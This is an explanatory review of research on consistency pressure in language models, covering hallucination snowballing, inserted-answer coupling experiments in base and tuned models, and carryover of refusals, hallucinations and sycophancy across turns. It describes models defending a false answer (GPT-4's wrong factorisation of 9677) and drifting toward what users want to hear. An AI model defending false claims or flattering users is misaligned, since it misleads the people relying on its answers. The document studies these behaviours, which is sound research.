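# Why language models stay consistent with what they have already said: imitation of human text, learned characters and post-training incentives

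## What consistency pressure is, and three explanations of it

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and estimating again, so whatever it has already written is part of the input for what it writes next. Language models tend to stay consistent with that earlier text. After a model gives an answer, its next sentences mostly support it, even when the answer is wrong and the same model rejects the supporting claims in a new conversation. The cause is an open question, but there are three possible explanations. Models learn from human documents, which are mostly self-consistent. From the same documents, they learn to write as particular kinds of character, some of whom stand by what they say. Developers then train them further to be useful assistants, and that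 training may reward steadiness or agreeableness.

An arithmetic example shows this tendency. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether 9677 is prime, which it is. GPT-4 said no and supported its answer with a false factorisation, 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). Yet in a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677, so ignorance of the arithmetic does not explain the mistake. It seems much more likely that GPT-4 gave the false factorisation because it had already answered "No". Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that it gets worse as models grow.

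A newer case looks like consistency pressure but may not be. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that the car wash is 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, often after weighing factors such as the weather and the effort, and reasoning at length before answering hardly helped. Jo then used a second model, built to answer questions about the first model's internal states, to read those states just before the answer appeared. It read "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. It also read "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". The sample is tiny and covers one question, and Jo calls the result preliminary, but it points to a difficulty in identifying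 consistency pressure. If the question itself tilts the model towards "walk", it could produce both the bad answer and the bad argument, and the written answer need not have influenced the argument.

Consistency pressure is the measurable pull of a model's earlier statements on its later ones, beyond what the question and the evidence would produce without them. A model giving a wrong answer and then defending it is not enough to show this pressure, because the model might have made the same argument without having given the answer first. Measuring it requires changing the earlier statement and keeping everything else the same.

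Chat models make this easy. Markers in the text label each turn of a conversation as the user's or the model's, and the model's own turn is simply the part that carries the model's label, whoever wrote it. An experimenter can write into it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put "Yes" there in one conversation and "No" in another, then asked a different question about the same thing: first whether chess is a sport, say, and next whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong's measure, the coupling, is

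coupling = log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after an inserted "Yes" − the same log-odds after an inserted "No",

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No". If a model answers "Yes" to the second question 60% of the time after a "Yes" and 40% after a "No", the coupling is 0.81. If the first answer makes no difference, it is zero. The two conversations differ in one word, so that word must account for any difference in the second answer. What one gives up is naturalness, since the model never arrived at the inserted answer itself, and Armstrong grants that answers of the model's own making may act differently.

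The word "consistency" has other uses, and *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, found no agreed definition. Very often researchers mean that a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of a question, or to the same question asked several times. Such tests compare separate conversations, so no earlier answer is present to influence a later one, and a model could pass them perfectly without showing any consistency pressure. Conversely, a model that says "Yes" in half of all fresh conversations and "No" in the other half, and then keeps to its first answer for the rest of the conversation, would do as badly as possible on repeated questions while showing very strong consistency pressure.

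Consistency pressure is also different from logical coherence. A model's statements can fit together simply because it gets each of them right separately. Consistency pressure can even make a model less coherent, as it seems to have done with 9677, where the factorisation agrees with the "No" before it but contradicts arithmetic that the model otherwise handled correctly.

Copying is harder to separate from consistency pressure. Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, contain circuits called induction heads. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes them in simple terms as predicting B when A appears again, if B followed A earlier in the text. If "Yes" followed the last question, such a circuit makes "Yes" likelier after the next one, whatever the question. That would look like consistency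 pressure in a yes/no experiment. But this kind of copying can only make the same word likelier, and Armstrong found many pairs of questions where a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely. Sometimes a consistent speaker would answer that way, since someone who calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The effect might also reflect mere contrast, so it is clearer evidence against copying than for consistency. Shared wording is poor evidence of consistency pressure in longer replies too. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that all sixteen models it compared stayed closer than humans do to the words and meaning of the turn they were answering.

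### Base models, tuned models and the stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast collection of web pages, books, papers and code. A model with only this training is called a base model. It can continue a dialogue, but Chan and colleagues warn against treating what it writes as an attempt at a correct answer. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model may do the same, giving option C and then a sentence on why C is incorrect. The warning also applies to consistency, because human text contains retractions, rebuttals and changes of mind, and a good predictor of human text will produce those as well.

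The later training steps are secret for most commercial models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage, which developers call midtraining, added 100 billion tokens of selected material, and a third stage added 50 or 100 billion more, with many long documents. The released base model is the result of all three stages. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining material, so the base model has already been trained on the kind of text that assistants produce. An effect found in it may therefore not come from ordinary human writing alone.

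Post-training, in this broad sense, is everything after pretraining, and a tuned model is one that has been through any of it. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. The model still predicts the next token, but as Chan and colleagues explain, only the tokens of the reply contribute to the training signal, and special markers separate the reply from the user's message. Those markers do not normally occur in pretraining text, so a base model has no settled behaviour for "its own turn", although it has been trained on plenty of text by one continuing author.

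Preference training comes next in most recipes. The model receives two replies to the same prompt, and training makes the one preferred by people, or by a model standing in for them, more likely relative to the other. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then rewards a correct final result, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem, regardless of how the model reached it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, uses 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 150,000 preference pairs. Only 10,000 of those pairs come from the two collections built for conversations of several turns. Other pairs may contain such conversations too, but at least in this recipe, training has rather few opportunities to directly reward the model for standing by an earlier turn.

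The order of post-training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists open models with a saved version after each stage. OLMo 2 had supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in that order, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference training. One line of Olmo 3 models skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. If consistency pressure changes at a particular stage, researchers can use these models to find out which one, and whether the change depends on the training method or on its position in the order.

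### Why a pure text predictor agrees with itself

Suppose half of all authors hold view A and half hold view B, and each author states his own view 95% of the time. A predictor that has read nothing yet should give A a probability of 0.5. Now it reads one statement of A. By Bayes' rule the probability that this author holds A is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

The next statement is A if the author holds A and says so, or holds B and misstates it:

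0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

One statement of A raises the predicted probability of A from 0.5 to 0.905, and a second raises it to about 0.948, close to the maximum of 0.95. The calculation includes no wish to be consistent and no penalty for contradiction. The probability rises because each statement is evidence about who is writing, and people who have said A once mostly say it again. If authors stated their own view only 80% of the time, the probability after one statement would be 0.68, and if their statements revealed nothing about their views, it would stay at 0.5. How consistent a pure predictor is on a topic therefore depends on how consistent human authors are on it.

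This prediction is correct when a human author wrote the first statement. It can go wrong when the model wrote the statement itself, because no author's view produced it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, because a prize followed every choice in the records, even though the correct probability is one half.

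In their notation, the model computes P(θ | a), the probability that the prize is in box θ given that someone opened box a. It should compute P(θ | do(a)), the probability given that the choice was made without knowledge of θ, which is just the prior probability P(θ). Ortega and colleagues call the result a self-delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. An inserted answer is a similar case. The experimenter chose it for the experiment, so it is not evidence about chess or prime numbers, but a predictor that treats it like any other text will still update on it.

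Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, apply the argument to language models. Their example is a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and becomes more confident in it. They point out that a larger model with more data of the same sort would do the same, because the data contain no examples of what follows from an uninformed guess. Further training on the model's own outputs and their consequences can remove the error. They prove this for simple decision problems and demonstrate a reduction in small games, which differ considerably from a chat assistant. If the result does carry over to chat assistants, preference training and reinforcement learning could weaken a pull toward consistency that pretraining created, since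 both commonly use a model's own outputs.

The argument is weaker for matters of taste. Someone who likes chess will probably go on liking it, and a model that picks a speaker at random and then keeps writing as that speaker has made no factual error. Consistency pressure is therefore often harmless when it keeps a model's opinions stable, though it is a fault when it makes the model stand by a false statement of fact.

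### The three explanations and their predictions

Imitation of coherent text is the simplest explanation. It treats consistency pressure as the 0.905 effect on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest something close to this for their own results, that models learn to produce continuations that fit the context. If that is right, the effect should be in place by the end of pretraining, and a base model should show it without any chat markers. Earlier statements by the same writer should influence the model more than other people's, but both should have some influence, because different speakers in a text also share premises. Giving the model a new role should matter only to the extent that it changes the kind of text the model is continuing, for example from a quarrel to an encyclopedia entry, which is more consistent. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) offers some indirect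 support. Most of its base models followed a belief in the context that contradicted their usual answer at least as readily as the tuned versions did, although the base version of Qwen3-8B did so less readily. But these beliefs were stated in the prompt and were not the model's own earlier answers.

In the second explanation, the model writes as a persona, a speaker with lasting traits, values and habits, and this persona keeps its word. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of the general idea. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This explanation resembles imitation because the characters come from human text, but the two differ on why an earlier statement affects later ones. Under imitation, as in the 0.905 example, the first statement matters only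 because it reveals a view. Someone who keeps their word may also stand by a statement that revealed no view, such as an argument for a debate side assigned to them by coin toss.

This explanation predicts consistency pressure in a base model once the prompt has established a speaker, and little of it in text without one. The pressure should apply only to the speaker's own earlier statements, because one person's word does not bind another. It should not carry over to a new character, and it should be much weaker in a character whom the prompt describes as fickle or quick to admit error than in a stubborn one. The model should learn characters and their traits in pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning should then produce a visible step change in the pressure by settling which character speaks in the model's turn. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is consistent with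 this timing. It reports that patterns of internal activity corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. This finding would apply to consistency pressure only if the habit of standing by earlier statements had such a pattern of its own.

The third explanation attributes consistency pressure to post-training incentives, and its predictions depend on what training rewards. If people prefer an assistant that stands by its answers to one that wavers, preference training should raise consistency pressure whether or not the user agrees. Training may instead reward agreeableness, which makes the model prone to sycophancy, shifting its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear. In that case, consistency pressure falls when the user objects to the earlier statement, because agreeing with the user means dropping it, and rises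 when the user has accepted the statement and built on it, because dropping it would mean contradicting the user. The average effect in an experiment that mixes both situations could be zero even if each effect is strong.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning should have yet another effect. Rewarding the correct final result favors abandoning a wrong step halfway, at least on problems with a checkable answer.

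*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuned models held their beliefs more stably than their base versions in 77.8% of matched comparisons, though the effects varied a good deal in size and direction. The steadiness version requires a reward for standing by stated answers, but this added stability could instead come from training that made models hold learned facts more firmly. Such training would make a model more likely to correct a wrong answer inserted into its earlier text, and so would lower consistency pressure.

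| Explanation | Base models | Who is marked as the author | Change of role | Training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of coherent text | Pressure present, as strong as the self-agreement of similar human text | Same author pulls more; other authors still pull | Pressure follows the kind of text and the speaker that the prompt suggests | Arises in pretraining; later training on the model's own outputs may weaken it |
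| Persona that keeps to its word | Present once the prompt establishes a speaker; weak otherwise | Decisive: another speaker's statement binds little or not at all | Large effect: a new character starts free, and its traits set the strength | Ingredients from pretraining; a step at supervised fine-tuning, then shifts as the character's traits change |
| Post-training: reward for steadiness | Little or none | Strong for the model's own turn, weak elsewhere | Small effect while the model still answers in its own turn | Rises in preference training, or earlier if the example replies defend earlier answers |
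| Post-training: reward for agreeableness | Little or none | The user's attitude to the statement matters more than its author | Small effect while there is a user to please | From preference training on: falls when the user objects, rises when the user has accepted the statement |

Imitation alone can make a model keep to a statement in its own turn much more than to the same statement from someone else, because people in human text agree with themselves more than they agree with others. An experiment that finds this difference therefore doesn't show that the model has a persona or a trained loyalty to its own answers. To estimate the effect of imitation, suppose the earlier example has a second speaker, and that two people in the same conversation share a view 70% of the time. After one speaker has stated A, the other holds A with probability 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68, and his next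 statement is A with probability 0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.662. For the original speaker, it was 0.905. A pure predictor that had learned only who tends to agree with whom would thus show a considerable effect of authorship.

The authorship effect would be evidence against imitation only if it were larger than the corresponding gap in human text, or if it were missing from the base model and appeared during post-training. The second possibility is much easier to test, though the result is somewhat less clear for a base model such as Olmo 3, whose midtraining included instructions.

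The explanations are also compatible with one another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, before and after tuning, and found that the components that carry a stated opinion already exist in the base model and that post-training amplifies them. Consistency pressure could easily develop in the same way, with pretraining creating it, supervised fine-tuning attaching it to the Assistant, and preference training strengthening or weakening it. Finding it in a base model would then show only that post-training is not the whole cause. Finding the same amount before and after post-training would not show that post-training has no effect, because a reward for steadiness might have increased the pressure while the corrective effect of training on the model's own outputs reduced it equally.

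## How a one-word answer changes the next one, in base and tuned models

Armstrong's preprint of November 2026 compares how an earlier answer affects base and tuned versions of the same models. It covers 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral series. Nineteen are tuned and three are base models, each with a tuned counterpart in the set. In all three base models, inserting a single word changes the answer to a different question about as much as it does in most tuned models. Post-training therefore cannot be the only source of the effect, but it does seem to change its direction. After a "Yes", the base models become more likely to say "Yes" again on most questions, while most of the tuned models become less likely to. It is unclear which behaviour is more consistent.

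### The experiment, followed through one pair

Armstrong chose 120 entities, 30 each of activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions for each kind. The questions for an activity are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Two different questions about the same entity form a pair, and order matters, so each entity has 30 pairs and the whole set has 3,600.

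In one example, the system prompt (the instruction at the start of a conversation) tells the model that it is a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey and must answer with one word, Yes or No. The user asks whether chess is a sport, and Armstrong inserts "Yes" as the model's answer. The user then asks whether chess is mainly a hobby, and Armstrong records the model's probabilities for each possible next word. Armstrong then repeats the conversation with "No" as the first answer. The coupling is the log-odds of "Yes" to the hobby question after the inserted "Yes", minus the log-odds after the inserted "No".

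Suppose, with invented numbers, the model calls chess mainly a hobby with probability 0.30 after "Yes" and 0.60 after "No". The log-odds are −0.85 and 0.41, so the coupling is about −1.25. A negative coupling means the first answer makes the opposite word more likely, and a positive coupling means it makes the same word more likely. Armstrong repeats each measurement with a prompt that lists the words as "No or Yes" and averages the two results, in case a model favours whichever word comes first.

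A large change in log-odds can also make too little difference to the probability for a reader to notice. A coupling of 2 can move the probability of "Yes" from 0.27 to 0.73 in an undecided model, but only from 0.9975 to 0.9997 in one that is almost certain. In two thirds of the pairs that Armstrong tested on tuned models, the model was at least 99% sure of its second answer when asked that question alone. Armstrong therefore also reports the mean absolute change in the probability of "Yes", which gives little weight to such small changes but ignores the direction of change.

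In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) found the same problem with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of Armstrong's models. Its answers were close to deterministic for 17 of 18 question pairs, and Kang warns against treating such probabilities like the spread of answers in a human survey. Armstrong's basic result still holds, since the two conversations differ only in the inserted word. The share of pairs with positive coupling is less reliable, because it counts a shift in the fourth decimal place the same as a reversal. When Armstrong reran Qwen2.5-14B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, that share fell from 16% to 8%.

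### Three models before and after tuning

The three base models and their tuned versions compare as follows. Qwen3-4B has two tuned versions because its developers later released a second one from the same base model. A question counts as "read negatively" if pushing the model's internal state towards an earlier "Yes" makes the model less likely to answer "Yes" to that question.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions read negatively | Mean absolute change in probability of "Yes" |
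|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 48% | 49% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 52% | 14% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, later tuned release (Instruct-2507) | 12% | 96% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 44% | 43% | 0.09 |

The last column is the strongest evidence that post-training alone does not explain the effect. The base models have values of 0.07 to 0.15, but these should be near zero if the effect came only from a reward for steadiness or agreeableness. All but one of the tuned models in the whole study lie between 0.06 and 0.22. Tuning lowers the value in Mistral, raises it in Qwen3 and leaves it about the same in Qwen2.5, so there is no sign that tuning generally strengthens or weakens the influence of an earlier answer.

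The share of positive pairs falls from base to tuned model in every comparison, and it is below half in 15 of the 19 tuned models. The two tuned releases of Qwen3-4B have shares of 52% and 12%. Both started from the same base model, so the difference must come from something in their post-training.

Armstrong describes a single procedure for all models, which puts every conversation into a chat template, a fixed pattern of turn markers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* instead gave its base model plain text. Chat-template markers are largely unfamiliar to a base model, so it may not infer from them that one speaker is answering both questions. The base results show that an earlier answer in a transcript affects a later one, but they are weaker evidence that the model treats the earlier answer as its own.

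### The commitment direction

Armstrong also traced the effect inside the models. As a transformer processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to that list. Armstrong ran each conversation up to the inserted answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and subtracted one list from the other at the answer token:

d = h("Yes") − h("No").

Armstrong calls this difference the commitment direction of the question. The second question has not appeared yet, so it cannot have influenced d. The directions for "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" come from separate conversations. How closely the two directions line up predicts the coupling between the questions, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models. Correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remain after Armstrong controls for the similarity of the wording and of the model's states before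 it answers, so these similarities explain at most part of the relationship.

The directions for different questions share a large component. Armstrong averaged them to get one shared direction per model, and then removed it. Across a band of layers, he replaced the component of every token's state along that direction with its average value in ordinary text, so the "Yes" and "No" conversations no longer differed along it. This left at most 15% of the coupling in any model, base or tuned. Removing a random direction from the tuned models left at least 75%, but Armstrong did not run this control on the base models.

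The removal also does little general damage if it spares the first token of the text, on which many models concentrate their attention. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, then rises by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 tuned models and by 10% in the other, Gemma-2-27B. When Armstrong did not spare the first token, Gemma-2-27B's perplexity rose more than fifteenfold.

"Commitment" may be too strong a word for this direction. It is constructed as the difference between having just said "Yes" and having just said "No", so it could simply record the last word. Removing it should eliminate any effect of the first answer, including plain repetition. The direction also matters when there is no earlier answer. Removing it at every token except the first changes Qwen3-4B's verdict on 34% of questions asked on their own, and Qwen3-1.7B's on 40%. Most other tuned models change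 less than 10% of their verdicts. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no. It is also distinct from the "conversational-role direction" in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which concerns whose turn a text is in. Armstrong always puts the first answer in the model's own turn, so the experiment cannot show whether authorship matters.

Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently* describes the first answer as writing along the shared direction and the second question as reading it. To measure the reading, Armstrong added a fixed step towards "Yes" to the internal state in the "No" conversation and recorded the change in the second answer. The size and sign of that change predict the coupling well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.95 in 19 of the 20 models measured. The strength of the first question's writing along the direction is a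 poor predictor, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.29. So the sign of the coupling depends mainly on the second question.

Base and tuned models all have a shared direction of this kind, but tuning changes how they respond to it. Tuning raises the share of questions read negatively in all three matched pairs, starting from zero in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B. The rise in Qwen3-4B from 0% to 14% is uncertain, because the tuned figure varies by about nine points between groups of entities. Tuning may also alter the direction itself. Armstrong shows that the direction plays the same role in each model, but not that a base model and its tuned version have the same direction.

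Tuning can also spread the coupling across more attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. In the base models, the ten most important heads carry all of the coupling, while in their first tuned versions ten heads carry only 41% to 69%. In the later release of Qwen3-4B, ten heads are again enough, so tuning does not always widen the spread. The share also depends on model size, and is 28% to 40% at 70 billion parameters or more.

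The second question largely sets the sign of the coupling, which is hard to explain as consistency because consistency is a relation between two answers. "Yes, chess is a game" fits well with calling it mainly a hobby, and "Yes, chess is a sport" fits less well. If the hobby question responded in the same way to any preceding "Yes", the effect would be a habit of answering, unrelated to what the model had said. Armstrong's data allow a partial test. A question's response to the direction can be estimated from its pairings with all but one of the other questions, then used to predict its coupling in the pair left out. The correlations between predicted and actual coupling range from 0.17 to 0.71. So a question's response is partly the same whatever came before it, but in most models this leaves much of the coupling unexplained. Base Qwen3-4B also shows effects specific to the pair. None of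 its questions responds negatively to the direction on average, yet 26% of its pairs have negative coupling, which copying the last word alone would not produce.

### A change of system prompt

In the later release of Qwen3-4B, changing only the system prompt can reverse the effect. When Armstrong asked the same questions but told the model it was "a helpful assistant" instead of a randomly selected adult, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that carried the coupling under the survey prompt now had the opposite effect. The same change had smaller effects in five other tuned models. The share rose from 44% to 62% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 33% in Llama-3.1-8B, and changed by about three points or less in Mistral-7B and the two Gemma models.

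Kang found a similar sensitivity in the same release of Qwen3-4B. He asked pairs of questions in both orders and calculated how often the two answers disagreed. For one pair from a 1979 survey, a plain instruction to evaluate gave nearly the same rate of disagreement in both orders. When the prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent of that year, the answers almost always agreed in one order and almost always disagreed in the other. Kang labeled the answer options A and B, and swapping the labels also changed the outcome of his main test for four of 13 pairs.

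This makes the comparison of base and tuned models less secure than it looks in the table, because Armstrong ran the base models only with the survey prompt. With the assistant prompt, the later Qwen3-4B release reaches 81%, above its base model's 74%, and tuned Qwen2.5-7B reaches 62%, almost the same as its base model's 63%. Only Mistral-7B still shows a large gap, at 46% against its base model's 93%. For the other two, the drop after tuning seen with the survey prompt may reflect how a tuned model plays a survey respondent more than how tuned models behave in general. Running the base models with an assistant prompt would help settle this.

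The reversal fits the view that an earlier answer affects the next one through a persona, since the prompt changes who is supposed to be speaking. It fits imitation of text about as well, because a survey and a conversation with an assistant are different kinds of text, and answers may follow one another differently in each. Changing the character between the two answers would test the persona explanation better, but in Armstrong's experiment the same character gives both.

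### Whether a negative coupling is inconsistent

Survey researchers have long known that one question can influence answers to the next. Pew Research Center's *question order* distinguishes contrast effects, in which the order makes answers differ more, from assimilation effects, in which it makes them more alike. Kang describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 that shows assimilation. Among people asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% called him honest and 60% then said the same of Al Gore. Among those asked about Gore first, 68% called him honest and 57% then said the same of Clinton. Gore led Clinton by 18 points when each was asked about first, but by only 3 points when each was asked about second.

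Positive coupling looks like assimilation, but consistency sometimes requires a different word. Armstrong's questions allow a rough estimate of how often. Three of the six food questions ask whether something is a fruit, a vegetable or a nut, which most people treat as alternatives. Of the six questions about social groups, five are favourable (honest, trustworthy, competent, respected, caring about the public good) and the sixth asks whether the group is overpaid. Suppose a consistent speaker treats each food category as evidence against the other two, and "overpaid" as evidence against each favourable judgement. Then 180 food pairs and 300 social-group pairs, together 13% of the 3,600, should have negative coupling. If the favourable judgements support one another, another 600 pairs (17%) should have positive coupling. The remaining pairs could go either way, so the share of positive pairs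 in a consistent speaker should lie between about 17% and 87%.

Base Mistral-7B, at 93%, is above this range. Even if all its negative pairs were among those that ought to be negative, about half of that group would still have the wrong sign. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest tuned Qwen3 model, is more extreme. Every pair is positive, and the mean change in probability is 0.71, so that calling a tomato a fruit makes the model likelier to call it a vegetable as well. This is what plain repetition would look like. Kang gives a simple formula for it, in which a speaker repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers as if nothing had come before. If p is the usual probability of "Yes" to the second question, then

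P("Yes" after "Yes") = r + (1 − r)p,

P("Yes" after "No") = (1 − r)p.

The difference is r, whatever the two questions are about. With r at about 0.7, the formula reproduces both of the figures for Qwen3-0.6B.

The later release of Qwen3-4B falls below the range under the survey prompt, at 12%. Even if all its positive pairs joined two favourable judgements, about three in ten of those favourable judgements would still be coupled negatively. This is hard to justify logically, because someone who has just said that most nurses are honest has no reason to become less willing to call them trustworthy. At least some of the negative coupling in this model must therefore be a contrast effect or a similar habit.

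The other five rows of the table lie within the range, including the base versions of both Qwen models. For these models, a fall in the share of positive pairs could mean better logic, more contrast, or some of each. Finding out which would require asking people which answers belong together and comparing their judgements with the sign of each coupling. Armstrong instead correlates the couplings with the geometry of the model's internal states. The correlation is higher after tuning in every matched pair, for instance 0.81 against 0.61 in Mistral-7B, which might mean that the couplings in tuned models depend more on how the questions are related. But the couplings and the internal states both come from the model, so the correlation shows that the effect is orderly but can't show that it is logical.

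Contrast effects do occur in other judgements by tuned models. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those straight after an acceptance. Some of this gap may arise because accepting a proposal leaves one fewer acceptable proposal among the other 29, which could by itself produce a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points. The study's 95% interval for the gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points, so this probably does not explain all of it.

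It is less clear whether this kind of contrast explains Armstrong's results. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of earlier cases separately from their recorded outcomes. The facts produced contrast, but a recorded approval made a new approval more likely. Armstrong changes only the recorded answer, so by analogy the coupling should be positive, but in most tuned models it mostly is not. The analogy is loose because the approval decisions concern separate cases, while Armstrong's questions all concern the same entity.

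All of this evidence comes from one single-author preprint with three base models, two of them from the Qwen family. Armstrong notes that the answers are inserted and binary, and that a simulated survey is not an ordinary conversation. The study also doesn't test whether a model will stand by its answer, which is a more serious gap for explaining where consistency pressure comes from. The model gives no reasons for its first answer, nobody objects to it, and the same question is never asked again. The post-training explanations make their clearest predictions about cases where a model has given reasons, been challenged or been asked again. The study does establish that pretraining is enough for an earlier answer to influence a later one.

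### Carryover between a model's own replies

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied replies that the models wrote themselves. They ran conversations of 20 turns on six sets of questions and recorded whether each reply contained a hallucination, a refusal or a sycophantic answer, depending on the set. They then asked how far the previous reply predicted the next one. Their measure is the sum of two probabilities:

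trace = P(behaviour present | present in the previous reply) + P(behaviour absent | absent in the previous reply).

If the previous reply makes no difference, the two terms of the trace are p and 1 − p, so the trace is 1. The average trace across three open models was 1.31. Refusals were the most persistent, with traces of 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions, and hallucinations were the least persistent, with 1.13 and 1.12.

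Simhi and colleagues compared these figures with the models' hidden states, the kind of internal numbers Armstrong used to compute the commitment direction. For each behaviour, they separately averaged the states at the start of replies that did and did not show it, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucinations. Behaviours with larger angles also persisted more (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its state turned through only 77% of the angle on average, as if part of the old state remained. The researchers call this a geometric trap, but they acknowledge that the correlation does not show that the angle causes the persistence. Armstrong's removal of a direction is better evidence of cause.

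A trace above 1 does not prove influence either, because Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. A model that refuses one question about weapons will probably refuse the next, even without the earlier reply in its context. When they shuffled the questions, the average trace fell to about 1.06. They take this to mean that carryover needs a coherent topic, but the trace would also fall if the similarity between questions had produced much of it.

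One of their controls helps to separate the two. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected questions that had appeared both after a reply with the behaviour and after one without it, so the question stayed fixed while the previous reply varied. The probabilities they report add up to 1.17 and 1.05 for the two sets on refusal, 1.20 and 1.13 on sycophancy, and 1.03 for both sets on hallucination. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier averages, which cover three models rather than one. Still, the control suggests that a previous reply does influence the next one, but much less than the headline traces imply, especially for refusals.

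Simhi and colleagues tested only tuned models. They used the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also measured traces for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In their conversations, a kind of behaviour persists rather than a position. A model that gives a wrong answer about a mountain and then another about a film is not defending a claim. Imitation would predict some persistence of this sort, because a wrong answer is evidence that the writer gets things wrong. Training a model to refuse could also make refusals persist, and we can't tell how much each contributes without a base model for comparison.

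## A model's own answer compared with one attributed to another model

In Armstrong's experiment, the model is never asked the same question twice, and its first answer always appears in its own turn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, changed both conditions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model a question, gave it advice from a second model and asked the question again, with its first answer either visible or hidden. In a further experiment, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. Their July 2025 preprint, followed by a 2026 version in Nature Machine Intelligence, concentrates on Gemma 3 12B, a tuned open model from Google. Gemma rarely abandoned an answer labelled as its own, but when the label named another model, seeing the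 same kind of answer did not measurably make Gemma more likely to stick with it. Gemma also changed its answer more than was justified when the advice contradicted it.

### Hiding the first answer

Each question names a city and offers two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The model picks one by replying with a single letter. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two letters, after rescaling them to match as closely as possible how often the model was right on 40,000 other questions.

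The researchers then ask the question again in a new conversation. Gemma's own turn shows either the letter it chose before or "xx". The user's next message describes another model, trained on the same data, which is right on, say, 70% of these questions. That model's answer agrees with Gemma's first answer, opposes it, or is also replaced by "xx", which makes the advice neutral. The message ends by telling Gemma that it can change its answer if it wants. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points. Two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracies make 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions once in each.

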